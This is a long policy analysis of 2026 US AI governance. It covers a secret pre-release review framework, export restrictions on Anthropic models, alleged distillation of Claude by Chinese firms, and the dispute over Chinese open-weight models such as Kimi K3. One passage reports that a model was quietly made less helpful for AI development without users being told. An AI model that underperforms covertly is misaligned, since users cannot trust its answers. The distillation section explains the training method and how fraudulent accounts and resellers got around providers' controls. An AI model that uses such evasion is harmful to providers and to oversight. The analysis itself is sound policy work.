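The White House finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and presented it to leading AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. That day, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

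The executive order and press reports roughly outline the process. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The public release comes after that. If a developer submitted a model on 1 September and the government used all 30 days, the partners would get it on 1 October and the public might get it in November.

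The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", which the government identifies through a test of hacking ability. Both the test and its threshold are classified. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the definition covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a source said that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risks" had a clear meaning. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log all access, and even the developer's employees may have limited use of them. Limiting employees' use could matter a great deal, because a developer may otherwise use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside tests it.

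Open-weight models appear to be outside the scheme. This is an odd gap, because review before release is most valuable for a model that its developer cannot withdraw. But even if the scheme covered them, a voluntary American scheme could do little about Chinese developers.

The government has reasonable grounds for keeping some of this secret. Publishing the test would show adversaries which abilities most worry American agencies, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. These reasons apply to the test, which the executive order explicitly classifies, but much less to the unclassified rules on deadlines, confidentiality and the choice of partners. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who argued that the rules being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That explains why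 the government is allowed to withhold the rules but gives no reason for withholding them.

The criticism comes from people with different political views. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, argues that rules for protecting the public do not work if only companies know what they are. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller companies object on commercial grounds. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and customers might come to prefer models that appear to have government approval.

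The critics have the better argument about procedure. The US government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes, how a developer can appeal and how a company becomes a trusted partner, just as an examination board can publish its syllabus and marking rules without releasing the questions in advance. This would make it easier to tell whether officials treat rival companies equally, one of the main doubts about the June order.

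It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is, because any developer that considers skipping the review will remember what happened to Fable 5. Anthropic itself wants Congress to let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. That would be formally more coercive than the present framework, but easier to predict and challenge.

A 30-day review might not have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic says it spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, AISI and others before launch, but the government still received Amazon's report within three days of the release. More testing would probably find some bypasses earlier, but people will keep finding new ones after release. The government and developers also need a procedure for deciding when a new bypass justifies a repair, a partial restriction or a shutdown.

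### Effects on defenders and allies

CEPA, an American think tank that works on Europe, argues that the order hurt the defenders it was supposed to protect. This is true of organisations using Mythos 5. Some American ones lost access for about two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the remaining American and international partners. Two days after the government imposed the restrictions, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked it to lift them.

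The damage to defence was probably modest, however. Fable 5 already passed most requests about hacking to Opus 4.8, which stayed available, and open-source maintainers already had more reported flaws than they could repair in two weeks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a more immediate problem for businesses that had built Fable 5 into their daily operations, some of which stopped in the middle of tasks.

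The effect on trust may last longer. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the order showed a foreign government could withdraw that access within days, without published criteria or a contractual remedy. French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes attempts at the G7 summit in June to renegotiate a trusted-partner scheme for advanced AI. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments would qualify under the new framework, it got no answer.

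Woodward and Rogoyski compare these countries' position with their earlier dependence on GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe eventually paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades as a US ally. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate because the cost of building a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. An adequate navigation system also stays adequate for a long time, whereas a national AI model could be obsolete before the government has finished paying for it.

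They therefore recommend several cheaper precautions. Governments could negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers in their own countries, keep open-weight models as a backup, pool resources with neighbours and continue to invest in basic security. These seem sensible, though the guarantees would have to come from the US government, since Anthropic could not have promised to ignore a legal order. A guaranteed notice period would help even if the US government kept the final say. Relying on open-weight models also carries a political risk, because China could stop its companies from publishing future ones. Copies already downloaded would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer models.

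Woodward and Rogoyski also concede that the security risk is mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings. And the order does not seem to have targeted allies. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that officials probably used export controls because they were the only legal tool immediately available. Americans also lost access to the models. This is fairly good evidence about the government's motives, but it may not reassure a European ministry, which would lose access whatever the motive.

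### Whether users moved to open-weight models

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that competitors reacted quickly. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that users anywhere could download and run themselves. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as offering frontier ability without the risk of export controls. CEPA claims that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers, and mentions Chinese open-weight models as an alternative.

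This shows that rivals expected fear of American controls to help sell their products, and that commentators found this plausible, but it does not show that customers switched. Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order affected at most the timing and advertising of its release.

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The two figures may not be comparable, since the second covers only the top models, but the increase was clearly large. The June 2026 order cannot explain most of it, because the period began about a year and a half earlier. Low prices and better models are more likely explanations. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they have chosen a service that makes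 switching easy. A bank with an annual contract might take much longer to switch, or never switch.

The order may still have added to the trend. Weekly figures would test this better, especially if they showed a jump in open-weight use after 12 June among people who had been using Fable 5. If those people stayed with the open models after 1 July, the order probably changed their minds about relying on American suppliers, whereas returning to Fable 5 would suggest they had only needed a substitute for three weeks.

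## Copying a model through its outputs

The June export order restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models. But anyone who can use a model may also be able to distil it by saving its answers and training another model on them.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the *teacher* and the model in training the *student*. The student's developer usually goes through four steps:

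1. Write or collect prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty programs.
2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save the answers, with the reasoning behind them if possible.
3. Throw out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. Train the student on the rest.

In the last step, the student reads a prompt *x* and predicts the teacher's answer one short piece of text at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights *θ* to reduce

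*L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)*

where *yₜ* is the next piece of the teacher's answer and *p_θ* is the probability the student gave it. The loss is large when that probability is low. Answers that include the reasoning are worth more than bare conclusions because the student gets practice at every step.

A teacher model can also grade answers, which lets a student model learn by trial and error. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric.

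Small projects need few examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They used another OpenAI model to translate the answers and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

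AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and distillation is not illegal in itself. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use, often through false accounts.

### What the student learns

Skills visible in the text of an answer seem to transfer well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company's own experiments found significant gains in coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and tool use. The company needed fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had allegedly collected, but it published no figures.

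However, distilled models can perform comparably to the original on some benchmarks without fully replicating it, according to a White House memorandum summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Obscure knowledge and judgement in unfamiliar situations probably transfer worst, because the student trains only on what the prompts happen to cover. This is inferred from how the training works, and experiments comparing how well different abilities transfer would be better evidence.

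Anthropic also says that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps with almost any task. If so, a provider cannot prevent those abilities from being copied just by blocking questions about them. But Anthropic gives no figures for this either, and it has a commercial interest in emphasising the dangers of distillation.

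*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) measured how often student models picked up a teacher's tendency to delete things. When both models had 8 billion parameters, the student's rate was 35.5%, compared with a baseline of 1.2%. At 32 billion parameters, it was 22.8%, compared with 6.6%. The increase was smaller, at 13 to 15 percentage points, when the teacher and student differed in size. Results for the 8-billion-parameter pair ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs, so a developer cannot easily predict what its student will inherit.

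Some refusals may also transfer to the student model, but a developer who wants useful answers has a strong reason to remove them from the training data. Many of a hosted model's protections, such as classifiers, identity checks and account bans, are part of the provider's service rather than the model, so a student cannot learn them from the model's answers. The student's developer would have to build its own safeguards.

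GLM-5.3's weak safeguards fit this description, but they may simply reflect how much effort Z.ai put into them.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a letter to members of Congress.

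Anthropic next accused Alibaba. In a letter to senators on 10 June, described in ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), it alleged 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report gave much larger numbers:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
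| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The report also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company.

Alibaba's total overlaps with the June figure, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. Many exchanges had purposes other than producing training examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from their own models, while saving exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

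The accusation against Z.ai is the most relevant to hacking. Anthropic says that before the release of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers used public data on software flaws to write capture-the-flag exercises. They then collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. They had first tried Anthropic's Fable, but gave up because its cyber safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use.

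If this is accurate, Anthropic's controls protected its best models, and Z.ai went to a competitor with weaker controls. It also casts some doubt on Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3's cyber skills emerged during post-training. Developers often distil at that stage, so Z.ai may have deliberately taught the model those skills.

Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

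In September several US government agencies also accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private talks in July, when, a US official told Reuters, they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

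The ministry is right that distillation is normal, but this does not address the allegation about false accounts. The charge of double standards is stronger, because American companies trained their models on huge amounts of text from the internet, often without asking permission.

### How much the companies gained

The evidence that Chinese companies collected Claude's answers is fairly good. Anthropic matched details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their services. Outsiders cannot check most of this because the accusers hold the records.

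There is much less evidence about how far the answers improved the companies' models. The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried, and presumably that it expected some benefit, but not how large the benefit was. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company's work. The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the collected answers, but only the accused companies could do that.

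AsiaOne reports that US officials consider distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What providers can do

A limit on how much each account can use may not stop this kind of copying. The 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter average only about 26 per account per day, which many ordinary programmers would exceed. A limit would be more useful against Alibaba's busiest day, when more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges, or roughly 850 each, though Alibaba could have spread even that work over more accounts.

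Providers look for patterns across accounts. A request to analyse some data is unremarkable on its own, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic uses classifiers to find such patterns and tries to identify the organisation behind them, because resellers quickly replace individual accounts. It can also require users it suspects to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail.

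Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 new accounts on Anthropic's developer service can't change the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on. Both measures respond to earlier successes by distillers, who will presumably look for ways around them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) says such defences are at an early stage and proposes judging them against attackers with a stated number of requests and of distinct prompts, since a defence that works against ten thousand requests may fail against ten million.

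Measures against distillation also burden honest users. Someone who connects through a privacy service may look like a reseller's customer, and a developer may have good reasons to edit a conversation. Researchers who study how models reason have less to study. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also made the model less effective at helping to build frontier language models, without telling users when this happened (quoted in Willison, 2026). This restriction targeted AI development in general more than distillation, but it means a researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model failed or Anthropic had limited it.

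Sharing information between companies would help, because Z.ai allegedly switched between American companies according to the strength of their safeguards. A provider could warn others about a network of false accounts before the network reached them. According to Just Security, companies have shared little because they are unsure what competition law allows them to tell competitors. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry about cybersecurity with a joint statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. A similar statement on distillation would take little effort and seems clearly worthwhile.

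### The response in Washington

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum (NSTM-4) that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation campaigns, but named no companies. It committed the government to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and "explore" ways to hold the foreign entities accountable.

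IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) objects that the memorandum did not specify penalties or address the advanced chips that Chinese companies need to use what they collect. The day before the memorandum, a House committee had voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would set out some penalties. The Commerce Department would identify and publicly name the companies responsible. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the *Entity List*, a list of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods and technology without a licence. The president could also freeze their assets.

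Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) proposes escalating in three phases:

- Add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List.
- Ban American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and sanction the resellers and individuals involved.
- If the distillation continues, block the companies' property and nearly all their dealings with Americans.

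At each phase, the government would say what the companies must do to get the penalties lifted. The article accepts that China might respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States cannot easily replace.

The Entity List looks weak on its own. The Commerce Department added Z.ai in January 2025 over its links to the Chinese military, but Z.ai still released GLM-5.3 and allegedly distilled Claude the following year. Listed companies can rent chips abroad, and some Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of a listing. Full sanctions would hurt more, but could also cause legal problems for American businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

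In July the Trump administration threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter against premature restrictions on open models, and OpenAI later joined them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign but also opposed a ban on open models. He wanted the government to crack down on large-scale distillation instead. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not added any open-weight developers to the Entity List over distillation.

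### Whether stopping distillation would lengthen the lag

The best evidence that safeguards against distillation would slow model development comes from Z.ai. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, says that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, which suggests a delay of a month or two from all causes up to that point. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad could delay the model further, but that would be an effect of chip controls.

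On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4. The company says a new design lets the model perform as well as models about three or four times its size. If that is true, Z.ai's engineers can make progress on their own, not only by copying.

The lag between American and Chinese models does not show whether Chinese companies rely on distillation. Just Security puts the average lag at about seven months since 2023. A steady lag would be expected if companies waited for each new American model and distilled it, but also if good engineers followed a leader's published ideas. The evidence on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is also ambiguous. Kimi matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, although Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5. But Moonshot had allegedly collected millions of answers from other Claude models, and these may have improved Kimi's general reasoning.

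Distillation is also hard to stop completely. A company that succeeds can publish its model's weights, and other developers can then learn from that model without using an American service. Answers that companies have already collected remain useful for a while. Even if every leading American provider improved its defences, the most likely result would be an extra delay of a few weeks or months, with a larger effect on developers that are short of chips.

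That would still give defenders some time, though not enough to clear the backlog of unrepaired flaws in open-source software. At the rate maintainers were repairing the flaws Anthropic had reported, two extra months would add only about 200 known repairs.

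## Kimi K3 and the debate over openly downloadable models

Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That gave governments eleven days to study the model before anyone could download it. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested the model's hacking ability together and published their results on 23 July. By then, officials in Washington were arguing over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in general.

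### The joint assessment

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on two tests. One is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, it measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The model might only crash the program, or it might read and change the program's memory. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code.

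K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model. But K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. K3's score therefore came entirely from partial attacks. These could save an expert some time, but a novice would probably not know how to finish them.

The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI had also used to test Mythos Preview. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, so K3 was roughly five months behind on this test.

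With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The test network was undefended, whereas a real company might notice the failed attempts.

The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. This is the right way to compare capabilities, but criminals have to use the closed models with their safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop the testers from developing exploits. The scores therefore overstate the closed models' advantage for criminals, and K3 may even have been more useful to them.

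The way K3 was hosted also limited the institutes to some of their usual tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, whereas the estimates for other models combine several benchmarks. ExploitBench gives the model the location of the flaw, so the assessment provides little evidence of how well K3 finds new flaws.

The reassuring part of the assessment was out of date within weeks. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes as more than double its predecessor's score. The two institutes had measured 24% for GLM-5.2, which is consistent with that claim, so Z.ai's figure is probably not badly inflated. In October, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded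 for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### How far behind open models are

AISI measures the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. In July, AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and found that it performed like closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models from most of 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months.

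CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the same model's overall abilities and finds them similar to those of a closed model from December 2025. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses general benchmark scores to estimate a lag of about three months for K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's next model. The table also includes Barry's estimate for Epoch AI.

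| Estimate | Open model | Skills compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | All abilities tested | About 6 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks | About 3 months |

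Open models are further behind on hacking in the last two rows, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the opposite. K3 fits the pattern in those rows, since Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found that it typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on the usual benchmarks, although it seemed somewhat brittle. Developers choose what to train for, so the lag on any one skill can change with each release.

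The length of the task also matters. GLM-5.2 was worse at attacking networks, which requires following a plan over many steps, than at short exercises. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer networks to test models on than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or loses track of its plan.

The estimated lag also depends on the end date used. A model that matches a closed model from early April is a little over four months behind in mid-August and over six months behind in mid-October. If Barry counted up to October, this could explain much of the difference from AISI's shorter figure. Raschka's estimate benefits from a newer open model and compares it only with publicly available closed models, leaving out restricted ones.

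None of these figures predicts when open models will reach a particular new ability. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 had repeated much of that jump by September. A hospital deciding how quickly to improve its defences would be safest planning with the lower estimates for hacking, which are about four months.

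### The July dispute

American officials had considered restricting Chinese open models before K3 existed. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List and drafted rules based on its powers over supply chains. Security agencies considered a public warning, and the White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation stopped all of these proposals. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument.

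Over several weeks, Lutnick debated how far to intervene with two other senior officials, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to a New York Times account summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. In public, officials defended open models in general but accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

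Nearly 200 American startups and investors, including Y Combinator, wrote to President Trump and Lutnick to oppose a ban, through a new group called the Little Tech Association. The Next Web reports that they warned a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked for targeted safeguards instead, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*.

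Larger companies made a similar case in a joint statement on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and the download site Hugging Face. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find and fix problems that a closed developer would miss. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

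A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has well over 200 signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's signature is a little surprising because, only days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI said that Chinese progress showed the need for a national framework to test new models and was not an argument against openness. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then the only frontier developer that had declined to sign.

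Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression, which it could do whether or not its developers published their weights. He also worried about misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models could be riskier than closed ones in this respect, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

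Amodei proposed stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He accepted that the tests would have to be global and would need the Chinese government's agreement, and thought this might be possible for biological weapons. He agreed with the joint statement about competition and customers' control of their data, but not with its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce.

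Amodei is right that a ban on business use, which would apply to companies such as Airbnb, would not stop a gang that extorts money from hospitals from using K3. His argument is weaker against a ban on hosting, since some criminals rent models from ordinary American companies and would have to go elsewhere.

Almost everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, the startups save money by using these models, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with them. Amodei's opposition to a ban is more credible than most of the claims because a ban would have helped his company. But the measures he prefers would also burden his competitors, and the New York Times reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

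Some evidence supports the signatories' claim about defence. ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai and several Chinese security firms used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. But they did this in organised trials, much as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. The trials show that such a model is useful to defenders, but not that everyone needs to be able to download it.

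There is also evidence of harm. In late September and early October, an attacker used a Chinese open-source security testing tool to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. A DeepSeek model powered the tool, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which relies on public reports. One campaign cannot settle whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall, but it does show that criminals can carry out attacks without the most capable open model.

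After the protests, the administration put off restrictions and concentrated on making American models more competitive. The framework it finished in August explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could do more than any American ban to keep future models like K3 from foreign attackers, because the Chinese government can stop a Chinese company before it releases a model.

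### What American companies use

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese open models with cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think AI could be harder to remove, because people can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

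IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

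Both companies said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. This makes their use of the models hard to track through spending. A rule against doing business with Alibaba or Moonshot also might not affect them directly, since they need nothing more from the developer after the download.

In their report, the chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative (described in Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). But Raschka estimates that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is still about six months behind the leading closed models, twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro.

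The chairs' concern about dependence is reasonable, but it is mostly separate from misuse. If a model has a hidden weakness, removing it from a power company's systems protects the company from that weakness, but does not stop anyone from using another copy to attack the company. The chairs make a stronger point about misuse when they say that someone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

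### What anyone can still control after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning things users cannot easily avoid. After publication, users of K3 still need the files and the computing power to run them, and businesses built on it also need customers who will accept it. Different organisations control each of these.

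**Download sites.** Hugging Face or a similar repository could refuse to carry K3, or ask people who download it to identify themselves. Either measure works only before copies spread. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives the size of the files as about 1.4 terabytes, so a copy fits on a large external hard drive, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. A repository can recognise an exact copy automatically, but slightly changing the weights produces a file that no longer matches. Moonshot's custom licence, mentioned by TechInformed, adds little protection because it deters only people who fear a lawsuit.

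Many people use an open model without downloading it, by sending requests to a company that runs it for them, as they would with a closed model. Such a host can use the same kinds of identity checks, classifiers and account bans as Anthropic, and these work even if somebody has removed the model's own refusals. In that respect, a hosted copy of K3 could be almost as well protected as Fable 5.

Hosts will do this only if they choose to or a government requires it. When AISI and CAISI tested K3, it was still running on a hosted service because its weights were not yet public, but the safeguards did not stop the testers from attempting attacks. The liability order the White House considered in 2025 would have given American hosts a reason to be careful, although it seems to have been about breaches of customers' security rather than attacks by customers.

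**Cloud companies.** A customer can also rent bare computers and install K3 without help from a host. The cloud company usually does not see the requests sent to the model, but it knows who pays and how many chips they rent. It could verify the identity of anyone who rents many chips, and cut off an account after a credible report of an attack. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes relying heavily on chip controls, argues that cloud services, identity systems and monitoring have received too little attention in the debate.

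A government can refuse to buy products that contain certain models. The Pentagon already bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and Senator Tom Cotton has proposed banning contractors across the government from using Chinese models. A large buyer can change which models honest suppliers use without a new law for the rest of the economy. These bans do almost nothing to stop attackers, because attackers don't seek federal contracts.

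After a model is public, adding its developer to the Entity List cannot undo the release, though it could make the developer's next model harder to train. If Khawam is right about chokepoints, the useful ones for K3 are the companies that supply computing power, at least while the model needs a lot of it to run.

### How long hosting remains a chokepoint

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the recommended set-up for running it has at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the set-up costs about $190 an hour to rent, or nearly $140,000 a month. Very few criminals own comparable hardware, and a cloud company would notice a new customer who asked to rent it.

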